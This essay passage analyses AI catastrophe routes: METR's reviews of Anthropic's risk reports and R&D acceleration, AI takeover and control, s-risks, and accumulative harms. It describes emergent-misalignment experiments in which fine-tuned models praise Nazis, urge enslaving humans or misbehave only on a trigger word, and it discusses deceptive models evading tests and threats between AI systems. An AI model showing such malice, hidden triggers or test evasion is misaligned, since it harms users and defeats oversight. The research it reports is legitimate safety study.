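Defenders would have advanced AI too. Companies and governments could use it to watch their networks, fix weaknesses in software and develop vaccines. Some defenders have already started. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, selected partners used them to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

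This worked because the defenders had the best model first, whereas in Bostrom's version the most capable system is the attacker. Christiano adds that any attempt to suppress influence-seeking systems depends on knowing more than they do. Once only AI can keep up with these systems, the defenders have to trust AI trained in much the same way, and it may have the same faults.

Still, defence is a serious problem for the single-system version if several companies have similarly capable systems, because a system that is slightly better than its rivals does not have a decisive strategic advantage. The same lead in time means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the leading company starts to improve its models twice as fast, a rival three months behind has as much ground to make up as one that was six months behind at the old pace.

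### What outsiders found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on danger and pace comes from METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without the company knowing.

METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their conclusion is reassuring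 about the models of July 2026, but it does not apply to more capable ones. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation of its argument that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

So it matters how fast AI capabilities are growing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on a combined index of benchmarks after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

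METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, partly because, in surveys and interviews, staff described large gains. That attribution is less certain than the acceleration, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Taking all this into account, METR estimated an overall speed-up of about a factor of 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

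NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that the gain may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could show others how to go faster.

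A doubled pace would become a runaway process only if each round of improvement made the next one faster, which people call *recursive self-improvement*. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes 70% as long as the one before. The tenth round would take about two weeks, and the total would never exceed 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many rounds there were. If shortages of chips or slow experiments kept every round at 12 months, ten rounds would take ten years.

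It is hard to distinguish between these cases using METR's figures, because they show a single change of pace rather than a series. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and changed its mind several times as more information arrived. Thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data from one company is limited evidence for that forecast, but the premise of a fast gain in capability looks considerably more plausible than it did when Carlsmith wrote. We can learn little from the same figures about what goals more capable systems would have or whether they could overpower anyone.

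### Alignment research and outside evaluation

Alignment researchers try to make the first two premises false. They look for ways to train the intended goals into a system, to read its goals from its internal workings and to catch it when it deceives them. They can test their methods on models they have deliberately made deceptive, which gives them repeated attempts that they would not get in the real case. Yudkowsky doubts whether methods that work on such models would work on a system that understood the test better than its testers did.

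Acemoglu proposes avoiding much of the problem by building AI for narrow uses, with carefully chosen measures of success. Such systems would probably be safer and good enough for many purposes. But as Yudkowsky points out, one company building a safe, limited system does not prevent another from building a dangerous one. Acemoglu's approach therefore also needs rules that everyone follows.

Outside reviewers can catch bad arguments before anyone relies on them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but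 considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The evaluators depended on the company for what they could see and publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing from it. Another weakness is that a test before public release comes too late if the model has already spent months inside the company, writing code and helping to train its successor. In this story, a takeover is most likely to begin on the company's own computers. Models therefore have to be evaluated before internal use too, and someone has to be able to act on a bad result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first step, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a reply that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he argued in June that the government should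 have the power to block model releases. That power alone would not cover internal use.

### The case for an international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that neither remedy will be ready in time. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, the first failure is fatal and any of several developers could cause it, then better tests will at most show people that they should stop. They want an international agreement to stop now. Governments would jointly monitor advanced AI chips, and owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring would be illegal. Countries that signed would have to be willing to destroy a secret data centre by force. Monitoring is more practical than it may sound because the chip industry is concentrated, as AI Impacts describes, so inspectors could begin with a small number of factories.

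A halt would have drawbacks, including delayed medical discoveries. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year halt would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This calculation counts only people alive today and ignores all other harms and benefits. A reader who accepts even Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% could find a one-year halt worthwhile, but only if it removed at least about a sixth of the risk.

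A halt would not automatically remove that much risk. Researchers would have to use the time to make AI safer, and the most reckless developers would have to stop too, because a halt by only the careful ones could raise the risk. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2022 that an agreement among the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. METR's findings make the software half of that condition more important. If Anthropic could double its pace without faster growth in training compute, a limit on the size of training runs would not be enough, and an effective treaty would also have to restrict research. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm on a researcher's laptop.

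Governments could instead build the monitoring system now and decide later whether to use it to stop development. That would cost far less than an immediate halt and be easier to negotiate. It would work if there were clear warnings and governments agreed on what they meant. But governments would act too late if Yudkowsky is right that the first unmistakable warning will be the attack itself.

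## How could AI cause suffering on a vast scale?

A sudden catastrophe would at worst kill everyone. Some people worry more about futures in which enormous numbers of beings stay alive and suffer. The risk of such a future is called an s-risk. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who defined the term in 2016, compare the suffering only with expected future suffering that people could do something about, so pain in a galaxy that nobody can reach doesn't count. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, says an s-risk has to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Even factory farming doesn't meet that threshold, although people kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

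### By-products, cruelty and nature

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An *incidental* s-risk arises when an efficient way to reach some goal also causes a great deal of suffering, and whoever pursues the goal doesn't care or won't accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. Future equivalents might include digital workers that learn through something like pain, simulated people whom an AI uses to predict what real people will do, or violent games whose characters have feelings. DiGiovanni points out that this kind of harm is unlikely if it turns out to be easy to build useful minds that don't suffer. If it is hard, preventing the harm depends on somebody caring enough to make the effort.

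In an *agential* s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred of another group or a wish to punish. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. A sadistic dictator with advanced AI might rule for a very long time. An AI could also cause suffering deliberately, because training made it cruel or because it is carrying out a threat.

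A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth starve, fall ill and get eaten, and the same could be happening on many other planets. Baumann worries least about this type, since nobody has found life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If people took wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental, not natural.

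Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and thinks that together they may cover only a small fraction of s-risks. A medieval scholar could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and we may be similarly unable to foresee most s-risks. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the whole category when one scenario looks silly, but it also makes s-risks harder to prevent.

### Three premises for putting s-risks first

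The case for giving s-risks priority needs three premises: that people should focus on the long-term future, that they should give special priority to preventing severe suffering, and that they can do this best by preventing the worst outcomes. *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) examines each premise in turn.

Future beings may vastly outnumber those alive today, and their pain seems to matter just as much even though it comes later. It is much less clear whether anyone can help them. A campaign for the rights of digital minds might protect those minds, or it might make people more willing to create huge numbers of them. Philosophers call this inability to tell whether an action will do good or harm in the long run *cluelessness*. Baumann adds that the larger the future is, the more people shape it, so each person has less influence over it, unless the present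 generation is in an exceptional position.

DiGiovanni, who works on s-risks, replies that an AI with fixed goals may gain lasting control. Those goals could then shape events for millions of years, and people would only have to predict what happens up to the point when the AI gains control. They would still have to know which goals lead to more suffering, which DiGiovanni accepts could be very difficult. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which DiGiovanni helped to write, considers setting aside the consequences that people are clueless about. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, it concludes that this favours helping beings in the near term. That is one of the better arguments against working on s-risks.

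The strictest versions of the premise about suffering hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of agony. Other versions give suffering extra weight, or hold that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Classical utilitarians reject all of these because they think enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. DiGiovanni argues that people who are unsure which view is right should still care about s-risks, since nearly every view condemns severe suffering, while views differ on what makes a future good. But nearly every view also condemns human extinction, and how the two compare depends on the moral weights a person starts with.

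Baumann supports the premise about worst cases by comparing three futures. One has no severe suffering, another has about as much as today, and the last has an astronomical amount. Suppose today's amount is one unit and the astronomical amount is a million. Abolishing all of today's suffering would remove one unit. Reducing the probability of the astronomical future by one in 100,000 would prevent about ten units on average, so it looks like the better project. But if the largest achievable reduction was one in ten million, it would prevent only a tenth of a unit on average, and abolishing today's suffering would be better.

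Nobody can measure probabilities that small. Baumann therefore sees a fine line between taking expected values seriously and *Pascalian* reasoning, in which a large enough stake outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. He endorses moderate versions of all three premises and rejects strong ones, which seems about right.

Estimates of the overall probability differ widely. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) rates s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'* tentatively rates outcomes worse than extinction as much less likely than extinction itself. These estimates partly cover different outcomes, because a future with far more suffering than today could still be good overall.

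Althaus and Gloor defend a higher estimate by pointing out that an AI without compassion could cause vast suffering in many ways, and only one has to happen. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will occur. If there were 20 independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. But the routes are not independent, because most of them require both digital minds that can suffer and an AI, or an AI-run economy, that controls enormous resources. If either condition fails, most of the routes are ruled out together, however many there are.

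80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on s-risks, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked donors for just $400,000 towards the following year's work. Someone who thinks s-risks are very unlikely could still want a few more people to study them.

### Alignment and the near miss

Alignment research would remove some of these risks, since a well-aligned AI might not create suffering minds even when they were useful. But the people who set its goals may not care enough about such minds. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) argues that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in society's moral blind spots. If an AI faithfully served people who cared as little about digital minds as most people do about farm animals, it could run the digital equivalent of a factory farm. An AI that faithfully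 served a sadistic dictator could cause even worse suffering.

Alignment may not be necessary either. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks could require solving only parts of the alignment problem, such as keeping an AI from being spiteful and making it less likely to get into destructive conflicts. Such an AI could still seize power and kill everyone, but it would be less likely to torment anyone.

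More alignment could even make things worse for a while, because it could produce a *near miss*, an AI with almost the right values. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik illustrates the idea with an email from the 2016 US election campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether a security warning was real. A colleague meant to call it "illegitimate" but left out the first two letters. A meaningless reply would have done no harm, but this nearly correct one let hackers into the account.

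In Tomasik's most extreme example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimises what it should maximise. Causing pain is not the goal of an AI that makes paperclips, but this one's goal would be to produce as much as possible of exactly what people dread. DiGiovanni recounts a harmless mistake of this type at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

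In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets the design of their minds slightly wrong, so they live with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in the reversed-sign example, because the AI would not be optimizing for suffering, but there could be an enormous number of minds.

Tomasik also offers a rough calculation. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, teaching an AI to oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that this goal gets reversed and the AI creates as much suffering as possible, teaching it does more harm than good on average. He calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that concern for suffering is helpful on the whole, though he is less sure about writing it explicitly into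 an AI's goals.

The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody does any alignment research, and also if the research succeeds completely. It peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on now. Tomasik doubts that near misses are the worst danger overall, because an AI with slightly wrong values might avoid creating the most extreme agony, while an AI that only pursues paperclips would have no reason to avoid it.

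A reversed sign is also one of the easier mistakes to catch. Separate teams can check the goal, and testing will normally show right away if a model has learned the opposite of what its developers wanted, as happened with OpenAI's model. A near miss would have to go undetected in such tests, which is more plausible if the error is subtle or the model is capable enough to recognise that it is being tested. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues more generally that reducing one risk may increase another. The possibility of a near miss is a reason to check for particular errors, but only a weak reason to do less alignment research.

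### Emergent misalignment

Nobody has seen an AI with a lasting wish to cause suffering, but experiments on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to many others, have produced models that express malice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

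Its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. They included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

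In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The effect also did not appear when the user had asked for the same flawed code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

In another experiment, researchers instructed an AI to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, which it often did with figures such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instructions and trained models on the numbers alone. These models also gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. Numbers from an AI without such instructions had little or no effect. An earlier experiment had produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word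 appeared in the prompt, and a developer could easily miss such behavior.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after merely learning to express a liking for unpopular music and architecture.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains such results through *personas*, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Anthropic similarly holds that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If so, a model that learns to slip flaws into a stranger's code becomes more like the sort of character who would do that, and takes on that character's other vices. This would explain why it makes a difference when the user asks for flawed code as teaching material, since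 a helpful teacher could write the same code.

The Center studies malicious personas because it worries most about suffering that an AI creates on purpose. It would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than sadistic, spiteful or eager to punish. It has also looked into whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*. Developers tell the model to show the bad trait during training, then drop the instruction when people start to use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training changes the model's character less. The method reduces emergent misalignment, but researchers later found that prompts resembling the instruction can bring the trait back.

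These experiments show that malice can appear by accident and from data that looks harmless. They are much weaker evidence that a powerful AI would pursue suffering as a goal. The researchers chose the questions, most answers were still acceptable, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. An s-risk would require a cruel disposition that guided long-term plans and survived every later round of training.

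### Threats between AI systems

Even an AI that isn't cruel could cause suffering deliberately, by threatening to do so to get its way and then carrying out the threat. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing resources worth 100 units. Each can irrevocably commit itself to a demand of 40 or 60, and backs the higher demand with a threat to create suffering that the other wants to prevent. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 units, and if both demand 60, they carry out their threats. The table lists A's payoff first.

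| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side demands 60. On average, demanding 60 is then worth 60(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, and demanding 40 is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Demanding 60 is worth more whenever *p* is below 10%. If A and B are each confident that the other will give way, each commits to 60 and learns of the other's commitment too late to back down. Both then carry out their threats, though both would have preferred almost any other outcome.

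Promising to back down in a clash would not necessarily help. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a case in which neither AI makes such a promise because the other might exploit it by demanding more.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, A and B could keep their demands but agree that, if both demand 60, they will run a simulation of the conflict and accept its result instead of carrying out their threats. If that is worth 30 to each on average, the bottom right cell changes from −50, −50 to 30, 30 and the rest of the table stays the same. They don't have to agree on what division is fair, but they would have to make sure that nobody in the simulation could suffer.

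A *surrogate goal* redirects the threat. A builds a successor that cares about one extra thing that doesn't matter to A, such as keeping a certain screen from turning blue. The successor gives in to threats against the screen as readily as to threats of suffering. If turning the screen blue is also slightly easier for B than creating suffering, B will threaten to do that instead. When negotiations fail, the screen turns blue and nobody is hurt. B loses nothing, because the new threat is as effective as the old one.

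A party may still have good reason to refuse the agreement. In the original game, suppose each side demands 60 in 10% of cases, the rate at which both demands do equally well. Each side then gets 49 on average, and they carry out their threats in 1% of cases. Under the agreement, a clash gives each side 30 instead of −50, which raises that rate to 50%. If both sides then demand 60 half the time, they clash in a quarter of cases and each gets only 45 on average. The possible victims are better off because no threat is carried out, but A and B would have done better without the agreement.

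A should therefore join only if B can show that its demands are no higher than they would have been otherwise. How to define that condition, let alone verify it, is still unresolved. DiGiovanni gives two more reasons to refuse. A party that stays out might bargain harder against those that join, and the parties might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

People could also rule out such agreements by accident. If a developer strictly forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available, for instance after a war. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, and asks only that AI companies avoid closing off the option. The larger benefits depend on AI systems being able to bind themselves and inspect each other's commitments, which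 requires much more than the ability to negotiate.

### Can AI suffer?

Some s-risks would have human or animal victims. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a totalitarian dictatorship that never ends. But the scenarios with the most victims involve digital minds, and they require computers to be able to suffer. Intelligence alone is not enough for that, since a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis without feeling anything.

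Animals evolved to feel pain because it teaches them what to avoid, and Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems that learn from negative rewards might develop something similar. The analogy is suggestive but incomplete, because a negative reward in machine learning is a number that makes a system less likely to repeat an action, and nobody has shown that receiving one causes pain.

Scientists disagree about whether the right computation would be enough to make an AI conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list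 features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system, and look for them in the design of AI systems. Finding all of these features in an AI would not convince someone who shares Seth's view that it was conscious.

Asking an AI whether it is suffering doesn't settle the question. A language model is trained on many human descriptions of pain and can produce another whether or not it feels any. If it works like an actor playing a character, as Anthropic suggests, it is also unclear whether a complaint comes from the actor or the character. A model's denial that it has feelings is unreliable evidence too, because its developers may have trained it to deny them.

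If AI can suffer, it can presumably also be happy. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI and might risk human extinction to create it. These utilitarians and the people who fear s-risks both assume that digital minds can have feelings. If they are right, more is at stake, but a future full of digital minds could still be either good or bad.

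If AI models had feelings, that would also complicate the remedies for the other stories. Researchers deceive models in tests, alter their goals and shut them down, and some of this might be wrong. Precautions that take little effort make sense even when the probability that models have feelings is low. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went much further in 2021 and called for a ban on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A ban that worked would prevent most digital suffering, but until scientists agree on what makes a system conscious, a company could not tell whether it was breaking the law.

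## Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Biased software, lost jobs and false information can all harm the same society, and a society struggling with all three may be less able to survive the next war or pandemic. In this way, harms that look moderate today could help cause an existential catastrophe, even without superintelligence.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to such a catastrophe. In the *decisive* one, a very capable AI system causes a sudden disaster, as Bostrom's calculating machine does. In the *accumulative* one, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken institutions over time, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. Gradual disempowerment is different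 because people could lose control without any shock.

A simple model shows why weaker institutions could matter so much. Suppose society recovers from any shock smaller than its resilience *R*, and the chance of a larger shock in any one year is

$$P(\text{shock} > R) = \frac{k}{R^2}$$

where *k* is a constant. If that chance is now one in 1,000, the chance of a collapse within 50 years is about 5%. If AI halves society's resilience, the yearly chance rises to one in 250 and the 50-year chance to about 18%, although shocks have become neither larger nor more frequent.

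Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices such as fridges and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the necessary taxes. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

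Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have made people distrust each other, which slows efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

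The trigger in this scenario, an attack that causes blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore supports the accumulative hypothesis only if today's society would have recovered from the same attack, and Kasirzadeh doesn't show that it would.

The final step is also weak. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Greater connection explains why damage would spread, but not why recovery would be impossible, and it also helps to spread remedies such as vaccines. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker hypothesis, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that need not be existential, and this is much easier to defend.

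### The polycrisis argument

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that make each other worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. To rule out the usual conditions for a sudden takeover, Bales assumes that at the outset no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions.

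The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with any problem. Inequality can produce a frustrated group of would-be leaders who try to overthrow the existing elite. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power to act may have the least reason to. People who disagree about the facts will also struggle to agree on a response.

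Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and compares this to NASA studying how a space mission might fail. A reader who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all three are true at 12.5%. A reader who gave each claim 20% would put it at 0.8%. Either reader could agree with Bales that the question deserves study.

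### From job loss to concentrated power

The accumulative hypothesis is easier to judge one causal link at a time. In the table, "observed" means researchers have measured the link, even if only as a correlation. A "plausible" link has a well-understood mechanism but no good measurement for AI, and a "speculative" one has neither.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Job loss lowers tax revenue | Plausible |
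| Job loss weakens workers' bargaining power | Plausible |
| Weaker governments and workers let a few people take control | Speculative |
| False information lowers trust | Observed, but the effect is small |
| Low trust worsens the response to a crisis | Observed, as a correlation |
| A failed response leads to permanent collapse | Speculative |

The first chain has barely begun, since employment figures show no mass displacement. Such displacement would matter for tax because about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *The future of tax policy*. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that an employer who replaces a person with AI also stops paying that worker's payroll tax.

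The think tank ITIF disputes this link. According to its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped at all, and to about 21% within ten years for revenue to stay down. But in the model, revenue grows by about 4% a year when labour's share is stable, roughly twice the American economy's long-run growth after inflation. With 2% growth, the same method shows revenue dropping after a first-year fall of about two percentage points instead of five. On the other hand, the model ignores any tax on the profits that replace wages, which makes revenue look more fragile than it is.

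Governments can also adapt by shifting taxes from labour to consumption, including AI services that people buy, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. They warn that this might not be enough if AI systems one day ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned.

Workers could lose bargaining power even if they keep their jobs. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that software that manages each worker separately breaks up what used to be a collective negotiation. People without jobs have even less to bargain with.

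The last link is the weakest. It relies partly on a comparison, also used in the gradual disempowerment argument, between a state funded by AI revenue and one funded by oil. *Position* (2026) proposes introducing a tax on AI output before governments lose their reason to serve citizens. Norway is an obvious counterexample to the comparison, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which supports the advice to act early.

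This comparison also shows that *power concentration* can come about in two conflicting ways. Governments may lose revenue and become too weak to restrain companies, or they may collect plenty of revenue from AI and become too independent of their citizens. Power ends up with companies in the first case and with governments in the second, and the two cases call for different remedies.

Power is already very unequal. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion, though global income inequality is falling. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

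Such a future would connect several of the stories. Unemployment could help bring it about, and a permanent concentration of power could itself be an existential catastrophe. Concentrated power could also make an AI takeover easier. Bales points out that a system working for a very powerful actor would start with a great deal of power and might need to defeat only a few rivals. Similarly, one explanation of why Spain conquered parts of South America more easily than North America is that power there was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture most of it. If the person in charge were cruel, concentrated power could also lead to mass suffering.

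### From false information to failed crisis response

The second chain has better evidence, though some of it points the other way. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung took one of two quizzes. One was about current affairs. In the other, readers had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, and they got only 28% of the answers right. These readers became more worried about misinformation, and their trust in news fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, a very small amount.

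But they also visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. When fakes are common, a source that checks its facts becomes more valuable, even to people who trust it slightly less. The experiment tested awareness of fakes, not repeated exposure to them. Nearly all the participants already subscribed to a serious newspaper, so people who rely on social media may react differently.

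Low trust seems to make a crisis worse. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

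The German experiment measured trust in news, while the pandemic study found its strongest effect for trust in other people. A reader can doubt a photograph and still trust the neighbours, so the chain also requires distrust of media to spread to other people, which neither study shows.

The stronger connection may be economic. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, a study of American states, reports that worsening conditions for poorer Americans without degrees have weakened their trust in others. Countries with low trust had more infections, so job losses could damage the response to a pandemic. The accumulative hypothesis depends on interactions of this kind, although the countries with low trust did not collapse.

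### Adaptation, cancellation and refutation

Hardship can also make a society stronger. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to identify 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Populations that suffered downturns more often tended to lose less in each one and to recover better. This counts against the idea that repeated shocks simply wear a society down, but it offers limited comfort because the typical downturn lasted about a century, and societies today depend on shared software in a way that prehistoric ones did not.

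More recent history gives the hypothesis some support. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) collects more than 150 past crises and finds that slow pressures often make a society vulnerable to a sudden trigger. Living standards fall, too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions, and the state runs short of money. Outcomes varied widely, though. In the early nineteenth century, England and France had a similar climate and both had angry, impoverished workers, but only France went through a series of revolutions. Because the study started from crises, it also provides little evidence about how often the same pressures build up without causing one. The paper is not independent support for Bales either, since he relies partly on a theory by Peter Turchin, one of its co-authors.

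Harms can also offset each other. A dramatic AI accident might lead to strict rules that prevent other harms, and people who distrust everything they see are harder to fool with propaganda. Bales acknowledges such effects but expects harmful interactions to dominate in the scenarios where things go badly wrong. That is probably true, but only because Bales chose the scenarios for their bad outcomes, so we can't infer from it which effects would dominate in a typical future.

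The most serious problem with the theory is that almost any evidence can fit it. It counts both more surveillance and a state too weak to catch terrorists as harms. A quiet decade could mean that society is coping or that hidden pressure is building. Critics call the accumulative hypothesis too complex to be useful, and Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. But even a realistic theory has to rule something out, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie. Five kinds of harm can form 26 combinations of two or more, so someone who looks for a dangerous combination after a disaster will probably find one.

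### Telling accumulation from separate harms

Researchers could make the hypothesis testable by committing to predictions in advance. Let *A* be the severity of one harm, such as cyberattacks, and *B* the severity of another, such as distrust. The total damage is then

$$D = aA + bB + cAB$$

If *c* is zero, the harms are separate and add up. If *c* is positive, they compound, and if it is negative, they partly cancel. Suppose a cyberattack alone causes 10 units of harm in a region and distrust alone causes 5. A total of 15 when both happen would mean the harms are separate, 40 would mean they compound, and 12 would mean they partly cancel.

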